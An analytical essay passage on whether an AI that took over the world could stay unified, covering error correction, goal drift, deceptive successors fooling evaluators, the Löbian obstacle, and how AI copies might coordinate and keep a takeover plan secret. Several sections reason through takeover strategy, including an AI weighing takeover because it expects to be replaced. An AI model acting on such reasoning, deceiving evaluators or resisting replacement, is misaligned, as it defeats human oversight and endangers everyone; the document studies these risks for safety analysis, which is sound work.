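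Codes and voting correct small errors. Larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre, are rare and easy to notice, so the institution can keep copies in many places and replace any it loses. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction per year, and rebuilds a lost site by the end of the year. If the accidents are independent, it would lose all five in the same year about once in 10 billion years.

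Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could wipe out the stored values, which could otherwise survive for millions of years or more. They don't think most natural catastrophes would be enough. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that plants need, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power.

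They also apply the argument to natural selection. Biological diseases evolve because organisms occasionally make errors in copying DNA or RNA, while digital error correction could reduce such errors to practically zero. They accept that AIs with different histories would still vary, but expect supervision and frequent resets to keep the variation small. The calculations above strongly support the claim about copying errors, but not the expectation that variation from different histories would stay small, because codes and hashes can't remove what an AI has learned.

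*AGI and Lock-in* leaves aside what would happen after an AI takeover. Its argument about storage should still apply, since an error-correcting code protects a file equally well whatever goals the file contains.

*Digital Error Correction and Lock-In*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, accepts the argument about storage. Its author alamerton, the founder of Formation Research, contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's, where each succession brought a leader with a different personality and abilities. The post proposes that people could end an unwanted lock-in by adding random noise to the AI's weights while it runs, restarting it regularly, or designing it to wear out. It adds no new evidence about how long data would last.

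These measures would have to be in place before a takeover, and even then a singleton could correct the noise as it would any other error. alamerton concedes that a built-in restart would fail if the AI could modify its own design. Restarts might also make a lock-in last longer, because they return the AI to its earlier goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest them for this reason.

### Self-copying spacecraft

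A singleton that spread to other stars would have to copy its machinery as well as its software many times, far from any help. It might use a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that flies to another star, mines an asteroid or moon there, and builds copies of itself that fly on to more stars. The probe is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that self-copying machines are possible in principle.

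Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that accumulating errors would bring self-replicating probes to a halt, which would explain why we haven't found any alien probes in our solar system. He took the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves, so a faulty ribosome can build even faultier ones. If the ribosomes are not accurate enough, they get worse each generation until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate instead settles at a steady level, as it does in normal living cells. A probe's cutting and welding machines would also build their own replacements, so they could decline in the same way.

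In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes loses 5% of its ability to function, so 0.95^n of it is left after n generations. Building a new probe takes longer as this fraction falls, and becomes impossible at 10%, after about 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but need 114,000 years for the next 100.

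The result depends heavily on the 5% loss. If each generation lost only 0.01%, the probes would last for about 23,000 generations and travel 115,000 light years, more than the usual estimate of 100,000 for the width of the Milky Way. Kowald grants that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to. Higher accuracy means more checks and more rejected parts, which delays the next probe. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most won't accept this delay for stars that their probes would reach long after they were dead. But an AI that doesn't age and plans for millions of years would have a good reason to accept it.

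The errors Kowald describes also occur in the hardware. The probes can decline "without a single bit being changed" in their computers, so error-correcting codes don't directly prevent this. They still help because a factory with an intact blueprint can reject parts that don't match it, as long as its measuring instruments stay accurate. The factory could recalibrate the instruments against something that never wears out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom.

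These errors would limit how far a singleton could spread, but they would not create defectors, because a badly built probe leaves fewer copies and gains nothing at the expense of the others. In Kowald's model, all probes of the same generation are identical. If some were better made than others, they would leave more copies, and selection would slow the decline.

Shulman considered the software in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), where he imagined two civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also put almost everything into speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. They therefore need not lose nearly everything to the Locusts,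 though Hanson's argument about the fastest colonists might suggest that they would. A commenter on Berglas's essay described the same strategy for a patient paperclip maker.

Instructions for what to do at the end are the only thing the Eudaimonians' probes carry that the Locusts' don't. A probe's AI program and scientific data might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), so these instructions might add only a billionth to its storage. Shulman suggested that they might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, and random differences, such as in the distances between stars, would matter far more. These numbers are guesses, but even if the instructions slowed the probe by a billionth, it would fall only 10 light years behind. Shulman also expected harmful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer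 than in living things, because the probes could compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes.

In an online exchange with Shulman, Remmelt objected that error-correcting codes can't protect an AI that learns by writing new code for itself. Shulman replied that his argument didn't rely on them so heavily. He wrote that codes can keep the original program available for eons to evaluate later changes, but "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning". A probe could keep an exact original alongside a version that learns, though the original might struggle to judge a version that had learned far more.

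Remmelt also warned that a defecting group might launch probes whose code mutates freely, and that these could outcompete probes that copy their code exactly if the flexibility gave them an advantage. But such a launch would be deliberate, and a singleton that controlled its launch sites could try to prevent it. Random copying errors are therefore weak support for premise 2, which has to rest on deliberate tampering and changes from learning.

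## Whether goals stay fixed while the system learns and redesigns itself

Suppose a singleton starts two identical copies. One spends a year running a port, where delays are expensive, and fills its notes with cases in which waiting for permission did harm. By the end, it usually acts first and reports later. The other spends the year investigating hardware thefts and comes to treat every unusual request as possible fraud. The system then makes a hundred duplicates of each, including their memories. All of them run the same program with the same weights as the master file, but the two groups behave differently because their memories differ, and any further duplicates will inherit the difference.

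Error-correcting codes can't prevent this, because nothing has gone wrong with the storage. The two groups may still have the same goals. Both might want only paperclips but disagree about when to ask permission. Even then, the port copies could become defectors, for instance by taking machines that other projects need more. But a singleton could correct a bad habit more easily if the copies still wanted what it wanted, since they would welcome the correction. So it matters a great deal whether experience changes only an AI's habits and beliefs or also its goals.

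### Whether an AI can learn without changing its goals

An AI might keep its goal in a separate part that it consults but never edits, such as a formula that scores possible outcomes. Learning would then change its beliefs about how to make paperclips, but not the formula. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this may be possible. But they concede that humans, the only general intelligence we know, don't seem to work this way. Our values seem to consist of many intuitions, rules of thumb and patterns of thought, which are mixed up with everything else we learn. If AIs are similar, they write, it is hard to be confident that new experiences would never shift an AI's values.

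They also consider why people's goals change. Hunger, ageing and social pressure can all change them, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. An AI's designers could leave these causes out if they understood how training forms goals. But people also change their goals when they learn something new or hear a new argument, and an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning.

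Even a separate formula would depend on what the AI learns, because it has to refer to things in the world. An AI that could arrange matter atom by atom would have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper is a paperclip. Palladium's essay argues that every value system has this problem, because its success changes the world in which its concepts made sense. Its example is liberty, which it describes as a clear idea in eighteenth-century America but an ambiguous one now.

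This is a good reason to expect a singleton to keep reinterpreting its goal, but doing so divides the singleton only if its copies reach different interpretations. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore favours a central interpreter for complicated goals. Other copies wouldn't need to understand the goal perfectly, as long as they wanted to do what the interpreter would recommend and asked when they were unsure. This arrangement protects unity better than it protects the original goal, since a mistake by the interpreter would spread to every copy. It also works badly across interstellar distances.

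### Remedies against drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several ways to keep an institution's goals stable even if the individual AIs that run it sometimes change theirs.

One option is to leave difficult decisions to fresh copies. The singleton would start a stored early version of itself whenever an important question came up, explain the situation and follow its ruling. This judge would be free of any drift that builds up through work. But the explanation could change the judge too, and might have to be long. A version stored before the singleton settled other stars would need to learn a great deal before it could rule on a dispute between two colonies. The copies that prepared the explanation would also have had time to drift, and they could influence the ruling by what they left out.

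To reduce this danger, the institution could start several judges, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. If the rulings depended on the order, the institution would know that something was wrong. This takes computing power and time, so the judges couldn't handle every decision.

Frequent resets to a tested state would remove the habits that copies pick up. They would also make testing easier, because a copy that runs for only an hour can't encounter as many unexpected situations as one that runs for a year. But resets would also erase experience, which is a small loss for a copy that sorts parcels and a large one for a copy that has spent years on a scientific problem.

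For research and engineering, *AGI and Lock-in* instead suggests review by copies that have spent much less time on the problem. The system would first look for the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skill it needs, then test the result. Once that AI began its research, the reviewers would have to approve each new design. They might not be able to tell whether a design was the best one, but they could reject one that looked dangerous. Review limits the damage a drifted copy can do, but it doesn't prevent the drift. It also slows the work, and it fails if the reviewers know too little to recognise the danger.

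Reviewers could also test a copy in simulated situations, but they couldn't simulate every situation. For example, it is extremely hard to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number, but easy to check them by multiplication. A disloyal copy could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two primes, and reviewers who couldn't find them would never see it misbehave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a copy closely whenever it receives such an input, or examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop AIs transparent enough for such examinations.

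Another remedy is to put a question to many copies with different backgrounds and follow the majority. This removes most random drift. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of having been misled by experience about a question, a majority of five copies will be wrong 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 0.03%. But some experiences might mislead most copies in the same way, and voting then makes the drift worse. If an argument has a 60% chance of misleading each copy that hears it, a majority of 11 will be wrong about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

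An institution could deal with shared drift by refusing risky inputs. If an argument regularly led copies to conclusions that less informed copies rejected, the institution could choose a safe but second-best option and build simple AIs to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. This would also block correct arguments, including some that the original AI would have been glad to hear. The three researchers accept that, in its extreme form, the policy would end progress in philosophy. They add that all institutions that pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, only those that refused to pursue it could keep their original values.

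The most drastic remedy is to halt all technological and social progress, so that the AI never faces a situation its original goals don't clearly cover.

Given these options, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. They are less sure of this than of their claims about storage, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They also point out that the institution could become stable gradually. It could first make itself stable enough to last a few decades, use that time to extend its life to a few centuries, and so on. The risk of failure could keep falling in this way, a possibility that premise 4 has to exclude.

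Their answer to internal rebellion depends on the same remedies. Some past regimes fell because their soldiers or police joined a coup or failed to stop it, and others because rebels could win even against loyal forces. An institution staffed by AIs that shared its goals would not face disloyal soldiers, and it could make itself far too strong for outside rebels to defeat. But almost everyone in a singleton made of copies is staff, so any rebels would come from its own army, police and engineers. The remedies against drift therefore have to work for these copies in particular.

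### Freezing or adapting

Critics of lock-in argue that a system must keep learning to meet threats it didn't foresee, but that learning keeps producing new variants. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that stagnation has drawbacks but is particularly confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because this would require no further progress. A country that stagnated would fall behind its neighbours, but a singleton has none, so it might be able to tolerate stagnation.

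A frozen singleton would still face natural disasters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. An AI that didn't depend on plants or sunlight should do considerably better. In one to two billion years, the ageing Sun will kill all complex life on Earth, and some billions of years later it will probably swallow the planet. A singleton that froze before mastering space travel could not escape. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider alien civilisations the danger most likely to end an otherwise stable regime.

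Freezing learning in only some copies could be worse than not freezing it at all. If the singleton stopped improving its police but let its engineers keep learning, the engineers might keep producing new kinds of defector until the police caught too few of one kind to stop it from spreading. If only the police kept learning, they would become the main source of new variants. The freeze would therefore have to cover nearly all copies. They could still adjust to the weather or the quality of an ore during a shift, as long as they returned to their saved state afterwards.

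But a singleton could learn first, developing the technology it expected to need and settling a few other solar systems, and only then freeze. The dilemma would then apply mainly to the period of growth, when the AI would have to rely on the other remedies. That period might be short compared with the life of the singleton, though selection and drift can do a lot of damage in a few centuries if copies multiply daily. A paperclip maker would lose little by freezing once further inventions no longer made production much more efficient, but an AI whose goal was endless discovery would have to give up that goal to freeze.

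In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century. He says past rulers couldn't keep their societies as they were because they grew old and died, new generations replaced old ones, governments couldn't watch everything, and natural events upset their plans. He adds that many modern governments want improvement more than stability. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all these sources of change. In his most extreme example, people who exist as software live in a virtual environment that resets itself whenever some key feature changes.

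Karnofsky is less sure about competition between societies, a criticism Robin Hanson had raised on his blog, Overcoming Bias. By Karnofsky's account, Hanson expects the population to grow until everyone must work almost constantly to survive. Karnofsky replies that competition might end if the first society to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

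A singleton that has defeated every rival has escaped the competition Hanson describes, but that competition could return among distant colonies. If one remote colony abandoned the freeze while its neighbours kept to it, the neighbours would be in the position of the stagnant country. They would need either a large enough head start to win anyway or permission to resume learning in an emergency. If they resumed learning, they could produce new variants again.

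Karnofsky also points out that a society that opposes lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, whereas one that favours lock-in for just a few years might make it permanent. This weakens the appeal to unlimited time in premise 4. Given long enough, a singleton may suffer an unlikely failure of policing, but it may also find a stable arrangement first.

### Effects that a code check doesn't see

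Some critics think that no check on an AI's code could keep the AI stable, because selection acts through a program's effects in the world. Suppose a singleton runs identical control software in two models of factory robot. One model vibrates less, so nearby sensors give cleaner readings, its factories appear more productive, and the singleton orders more of that model. The model has become more common because of an effect that nobody designed, although no file has changed and every fingerprint still matches.

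The critics argue that a controller can track only a small part of the effects its programs and machines have on their surroundings. It corrects the harmful effects it notices, but those it misses remain. Over time, they say, the whole system will come to serve its own maintenance and growth, whatever its original goal was. They compare this with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside the cats. A rat is far more intelligent than the parasite, but that doesn't help it notice what is happening.

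The robots show that checking files isn't enough. But the argument works only if the unnoticed effects are also large, since a slight advantage like that of Yudkowsky's nanodevice may never matter. The critics don't calculate the rate.

A singleton would also have an advantage over the rat, because it could count its parts. A variant has to become more common to take over, whatever the hidden reason for its success. An AI that counted each model of robot could notice the growth, compare it with the results, and set a limit while it investigated. This works if the AI records the right categories. It would miss the growth of an unnamed habit that occurred in every model, so the critics' argument is strongest for differences that nobody has thought to count.

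### A better version of itself

Whenever a singleton designs a more capable successor, it faces its own version of the alignment problem. It has to make the new system pursue the old system's goals, but it can't fully predict what the new system will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, uses the term Vingean reflection for an agent's trust that its future self will pursue its goals, without knowing exactly how.

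Keeping only the successors that score best could favour deceptive ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own descendants. It represents all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each program determines which new programs it is likely to design. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness. Fitness need not rise, because a program may design descendants worse than itself. But Harris proves that the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any line of descent can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only duplicates itself.

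He applied this result to deception by splitting fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from real capability + contribution from deceiving the evaluators

If programs can inherit and improve capability and deception independently, the contributions of both to fitness approach their maximum. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3. The best honest program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable deceptive one has 13 and leaves 30% more descendants each round. Starting from one in a billion, the deceptive program's line would match the honest one in number after about 79 rounds. The extra 3 units can come from any feature that makes evaluators overrate a program, intended or not.

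*AGI and Lock-in* recommends keeping exact copies to protect against drift. But in Harris's model, such copies preserve whatever has succeeded, including deception.

Harris suggests basing programs' reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for misleading human evaluators, but programs could still exploit flaws in the test (reward hacking).

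In a singleton, older copies would take the place of the human evaluators. They could easily test objectively whether a successor designs better power stations. Testing objectively whether it still shares the original goals is much harder, especially if it understands the test better than the older copies do. Objective tests therefore help least with checking for shared goals, which the singleton needs more than any other quality if it is to last.

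Deception is also unusually easy to select for in this model because it takes nothing away from capability, evaluators never get better at detecting it, and the programs neither communicate nor react to one another. A singleton could penalize deception by inspecting its successors' internal computations and rejecting any successor that appeared to be hiding something. If deceptive successors lost more through detection than they gained through better scores, honest ones would leave more descendants.

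Even then, a good average wouldn't be enough. Harris points out that a single disastrous program could outweigh the benefits of all the rest, even when nearly all the others are close to maximum fitness. A singleton that gave one untrustworthy successor control of its weapons could lose everything, even if no further selection took place. Refusing to build successors would avoid this risk, but it would also mean giving up the improvements.

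### What logic rules out

An AI might try to remove the risk by proving mathematically that its successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design is blocked by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

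The theorem concerns a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving proofs, that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. For any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

If T could prove that it would never prove "0 = 1" unless 0 = 1 were true, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

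Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will prove each one safe before taking it. To conclude that the actions will be safe, it needs to know that whatever T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it could already prove safe by itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can't show that its proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement. The successor would then be of little use, since its purpose is to make decisions that its maker can't work out in advance.

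This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. The AI could avoid it by giving its successor a weaker system whose reliability T can prove. But the successor's successor would need a still weaker system, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

Researchers have found ways around parts of the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes endless sequences of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some agents that act on proofs can approve similar successors in environments with a suitable structure. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in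 this way, and proposes two that don't.

An agent that trusts its future self without good reason faces a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day. If it trusts that it will press the button later, it can put it off every day and never press it.

An AI that works with probabilities instead of proofs may avoid Löb's theorem altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that choose the actions with the best expected outcome. It defines trust as not wanting to modify another agent, or one's own later self, when given the chance. Under certain assumptions, these agents have no reason to prefer modifying themselves. One assumption is that agents are rewarded for what they do and not for how they think. The simplest result for agents that make one decision at a time also assumes that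 the agent never gets stuck in a bad combination of decisions.

Demski and colleagues call this second assumption bold and unjustifiable, and give an example of how it can fail. An agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it should choose red too, and ends up with $5 instead of $10. Two copies of one AI could make the same mistake even if they had identical goals and neither was a defector.

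Palladium's essay draws a much larger conclusion from Löb's theorem and three related results in logic. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Tarski showed that such a system can't define truth for its own statements. Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The essay infers that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences, and presents this as suggestive evidence that stable, unified agency is impossible.

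The inference goes too far because unity doesn't require a complete model of oneself. No program can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but engineers can prove that many particular programs will, and a singleton could restrict its subagents to designs that it can analyse. The theorems also apply to a pair of computers that do a bank's accounts, which nobody expects to form rival factions. An AI's successor may be loyal even if the AI can't prove it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the Löbian obstacle prevents an AI from fully certifying its successor but doesn't make self-improvement impossible.

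Löb's theorem can even help agents to cooperate. Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that can read each other's code before they play. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both to defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they don't:

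1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
3. The programs' formal system can prove step 2, because it follows from FairBot's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system contains no proof that the defector will cooperate. The two programs don't need identical code to cooperate. Earlier methods checked that the codes matched, so a trivial difference could prevent cooperation. Mathematicians have since extended the theorem to programs with limited memory and computing time.

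Palladium's essay mentions this kind of cooperation but argues that attempts to build it run into the same theorems. For FairBot, however, the theorem makes cooperation possible. Still, the result falls far short of guaranteeing unity. It covers programs whose behaviour can be proved from short, readable code, and nobody can yet derive such proofs from the billions of weights in a modern AI model. The FairBots also agree on only one decision and could have completely different goals.

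A singleton that redesigns itself will therefore probably have to accept its successors on evidence short of proof. If each redesign had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting its goals, the total risk would be about 1% after ten redesigns, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. An AI that needed only a few redesigns could then freeze its design and keep the total risk low, but one that never stopped redesigning itself would have to make each redesign safer than the last.

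## Whether a short-lived singleton makes takeover less likely

Even if the remedies against drift fail and an AI that has taken over the world later breaks up, the breakup makes takeover less likely only if it discourages the attempt or helps it to fail. A government that will fall within a year can still seize power today. This condition is missing from the last steps of the argument, which go from the premise that takeover scenarios depend on a durable singleton (premise 6) to the conclusion that AI takeover is less likely than people suppose.

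### Splitting the probability

The chance of a durable singleton is the product of two other chances:

chance of a durable singleton = chance of takeover × chance that the singleton lasts, given a takeover

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of takeover is 10% and that the resulting singleton has an 80% chance of lasting a thousand years. The chance of a durable singleton is then 8%. If we lower the 80% to 30% because of the arguments about defectors, the chance of a durable singleton falls to 3%, but the chance of takeover is still 10%. The chance of a takeover followed by a breakup within a thousand years rises from 2% to 7%.

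The strict reading of Bostrom's definition, on which an AI that later broke up was never a singleton, doesn't rescue premise 6, because it changes what we call the AI without making it less dangerous. An AI that seized power could still kill everyone in its third year and split in its eighth.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that an AI with a simple goal may need to win only once. It also accepts that an AI can be dangerous without being able to reflect on its goals. The essay sees most of the near-term danger in brittle systems with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money, which could set off enormous failures. Such a system could do its damage long before selection had any effect.

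### How quickly the harm comes

A breakup can protect people from a harm only if it happens before the harm occurs. The simplest assumption is that singletons break up at a constant rate, so one that has survived for 50 years is as likely to break up in the next year as a new one. If singletons last L years on average, the chance that one lasts at least t years is e^(−t/L), where e is about 2.718.

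| Average life | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 10 years | 61% | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 1,000 years | 99.5% | 90% | almost zero |
| 1 million years | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 37% |

Suppose the AI does something that would kill everyone within five years, such as covering the world's farmland with factories. A singleton with an average life of 1,000 years would break up within that time in only about one case in 200. For an even chance of breaking up in time, its average life would have to be about seven years. The breakup would also have to stop the construction, which would continue if each faction wanted its own factories.

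The constant rate probably overstates the effect of defector selection in the early years. A coup can happen on any day, but selection starts with a few defectors and takes time to multiply them. In the earlier example, defectors with a 1% copying advantage took 5.7 years to make up half the population. A harm lasting five years would be over before defectors had much effect, unless they were already common at the takeover or had a much larger advantage.

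### Rounds of copying in a fast takeover

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast, suggests how many copies might exist before a takeover. Its leading AI company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a model at 30 times human speed, and later 300,000 at 50 times, so the number of copies less than doubles. Going from a single copy to 300,000 takes about 18 doublings, but if the company starts every copy from the same master file, selection has no long lines of descent to act on.

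Selection has more rounds in which to act if the AI replaces its copies every day by duplicating those that are running. A takeover that lasts a week then includes seven rounds, and one that lasts six months includes about 180. In a week, a single defector that leaves twice as many copies as the others would have only about 128 descendants in a population of 300,000. In six months, a defector with a 1% advantage would have about six, but one with a 10% advantage would have enough to make up half the population after about 132 days. Selection could therefore disrupt a slow takeover if defectors had a large advantage and the AI neglected to police them, but it would hardly affect a takeover that took days.

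Learning could divide the copies sooner. A copy running at 50 times human speed would do about 25 years of thinking in six months, plenty of time to develop its own views about the plan. The AI could prevent much of this by resetting the copies. In *AI 2027*, each copy's memory is a separate module that the company can erase or suspend, and an AI that controlled its own copies could do the same.

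### Copies that fail to act together

The copies might also turn against each other during the takeover attempt. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) claims that betrayal will never happen inside a single AI, because its parts have the same interests as the whole. Salib gives a reason to doubt this even for exact copies. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its goals may refer to itself. If an AI wants to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, its copy wants to maximise the amount the copy bends, so the two compete for metal from the start.

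But competitors can cooperate until they have won, just as two gangs can rob a bank together and then fight over the money. If every copy expects to gain more from a share of the world than from continuing to work for a company, every copy has a reason to help with the takeover and put off fighting the others until it is over.

Secrecy might be harder than cooperation. If each copy that knows the plan had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, ten copies would keep the secret 99% of the time, 1,000 copies 37% of the time, and 10,000 copies almost never. A conspiracy of 300,000 copies would almost certainly be exposed, but the AI could tell only ten copies and give the others tasks that looked ordinary. The chances also may not be independent, because the copies start out so alike that if one is willing to keep the secret, nearly all of them may be.

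The AI might also avoid using separate copies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable runs on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) as something like one mind, whose parts share memories and whatever they learn. When Sable needs a specialist in biomedicine, it builds a narrow version of itself and cripples it so that it follows orders. These details come from AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version of the story. The video's makers gave Sable many separate copies instead, to make it more like current models.

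A story can't show that anyone could build such a mind, and the copies of today's models are separate, but this one illustrates that an AI worried about its copies may be able to choose a different design. Coordination failures are most likely to prevent a takeover that needs many independent copies for a long time. Wu gives a reason to expect a slow takeover, since it takes time to turn a technical lead into control. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb wasn't exploded until July 1945, and even then the United States didn't control the world.

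### An AI that distrusts its successors

An AI that expected its copies or successors to be disloyal might never make them. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, explored this with an economic model of a paperclip-making AI. Under certain designs for self-improvement, the AI may choose not to develop greater power, because a more powerful system would be as hard for it to control as AIs are for humans, and might take the resources it needs for paperclips. Salib points out that the model depends on two debatable assumptions: that the AI can improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem.

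In a paper first posted in 2023, Salib argues for a similar conclusion without those assumptions. Training a successor with the same reward that shaped the original AI wouldn't reliably keep it loyal, because training doesn't reliably produce an AI that wants whatever earned the reward. Suppose people reward an AI for making paperclips, which it does by bending metal, and it comes to value the bending. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original now has a more capable rival that will use all the metal for casting instead of bending.

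Researchers have seen this kind of failure in a simple game. They rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need before it opened the last chest. Apparently it had learned to value the keys themselves.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), which analyses agents that can rewrite themselves, also provides some formal support for caution. If such an agent is imperfect at choosing the best action, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Incomplete knowledge alone doesn't have this effect.

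Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, improving itself, and aligning its successors. He thinks this order is by far the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would understand the danger by the time it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, if AIs get to decide. An AI that could align its successors before it could improve itself would have no reason to pause. But alignment would then have turned out to be easier than improving AI, which people can already do, so people would probably solve alignment soon too.

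### What would make the AI hold back

An AI that foresees disloyalty still has to compare a takeover with its alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values lasting control at 1, and both a failed attempt and a later breakup at 0. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success and the resulting singleton has an 80% chance of lasting, the attempt is worth 0.4. If the chance of lasting is only 30%, the attempt is worth 0.15.

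An AI that could get 0.3 by continuing to work for humans would attempt a takeover in the first case and hold back in the second, so expecting a breakup makes takeover less likely. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might value continuing to work for humans at only 0.05. It would attempt a takeover in both cases, and would hold back only if the singleton's chance of lasting fell below 10%. An impatient AI would also be harder to deter, since it could get much of what it wanted in the first few years and would care little about a breakup after that.

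The AI might also solve its own alignment problem first. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online essay, suggests that AIs may find an AI's mind easier to interpret than humans do, because they might "think" in the same language. Each generation would also only have to align a slightly more capable successor. The essay discusses trustworthy AIs, but a misaligned one could take the same steps. Salib thinks AIs would find the problem about as hard as humans do, because the goals an AI learns are spread across billions of weights and it can't simply copy them into a new model. Small errors could also build up over many generations.

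An AI could improve itself in ways that hardly raise the problem, such as getting faster chips, gathering better information, building narrow tools, or starting temporary copies and deleting them after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe for the AI, but replies that the AI might need a chip factory, which humans could notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. He also warns that a large group of identical agents can behave in ways that none of its members wants, as corporations and governments do.

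*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the opposite view to Salib's: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib's argument shows that this benefit comes with a risk, but the benefit could still outweigh it, especially for an AI that expects humans to replace it if it does nothing.

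An AI could refuse to improve itself and still attempt a takeover. Salib himself thinks that AIs short of superintelligence could hack computers, deceive people and control weapons, and that this could be as dangerous as nuclear war or a pandemic.

### The least cautious AI

It isn't enough for most AIs to be cautious if one reckless AI can act alone. If 100 AIs could improve themselves and each had an independent 99% chance of refraining, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them refrained.

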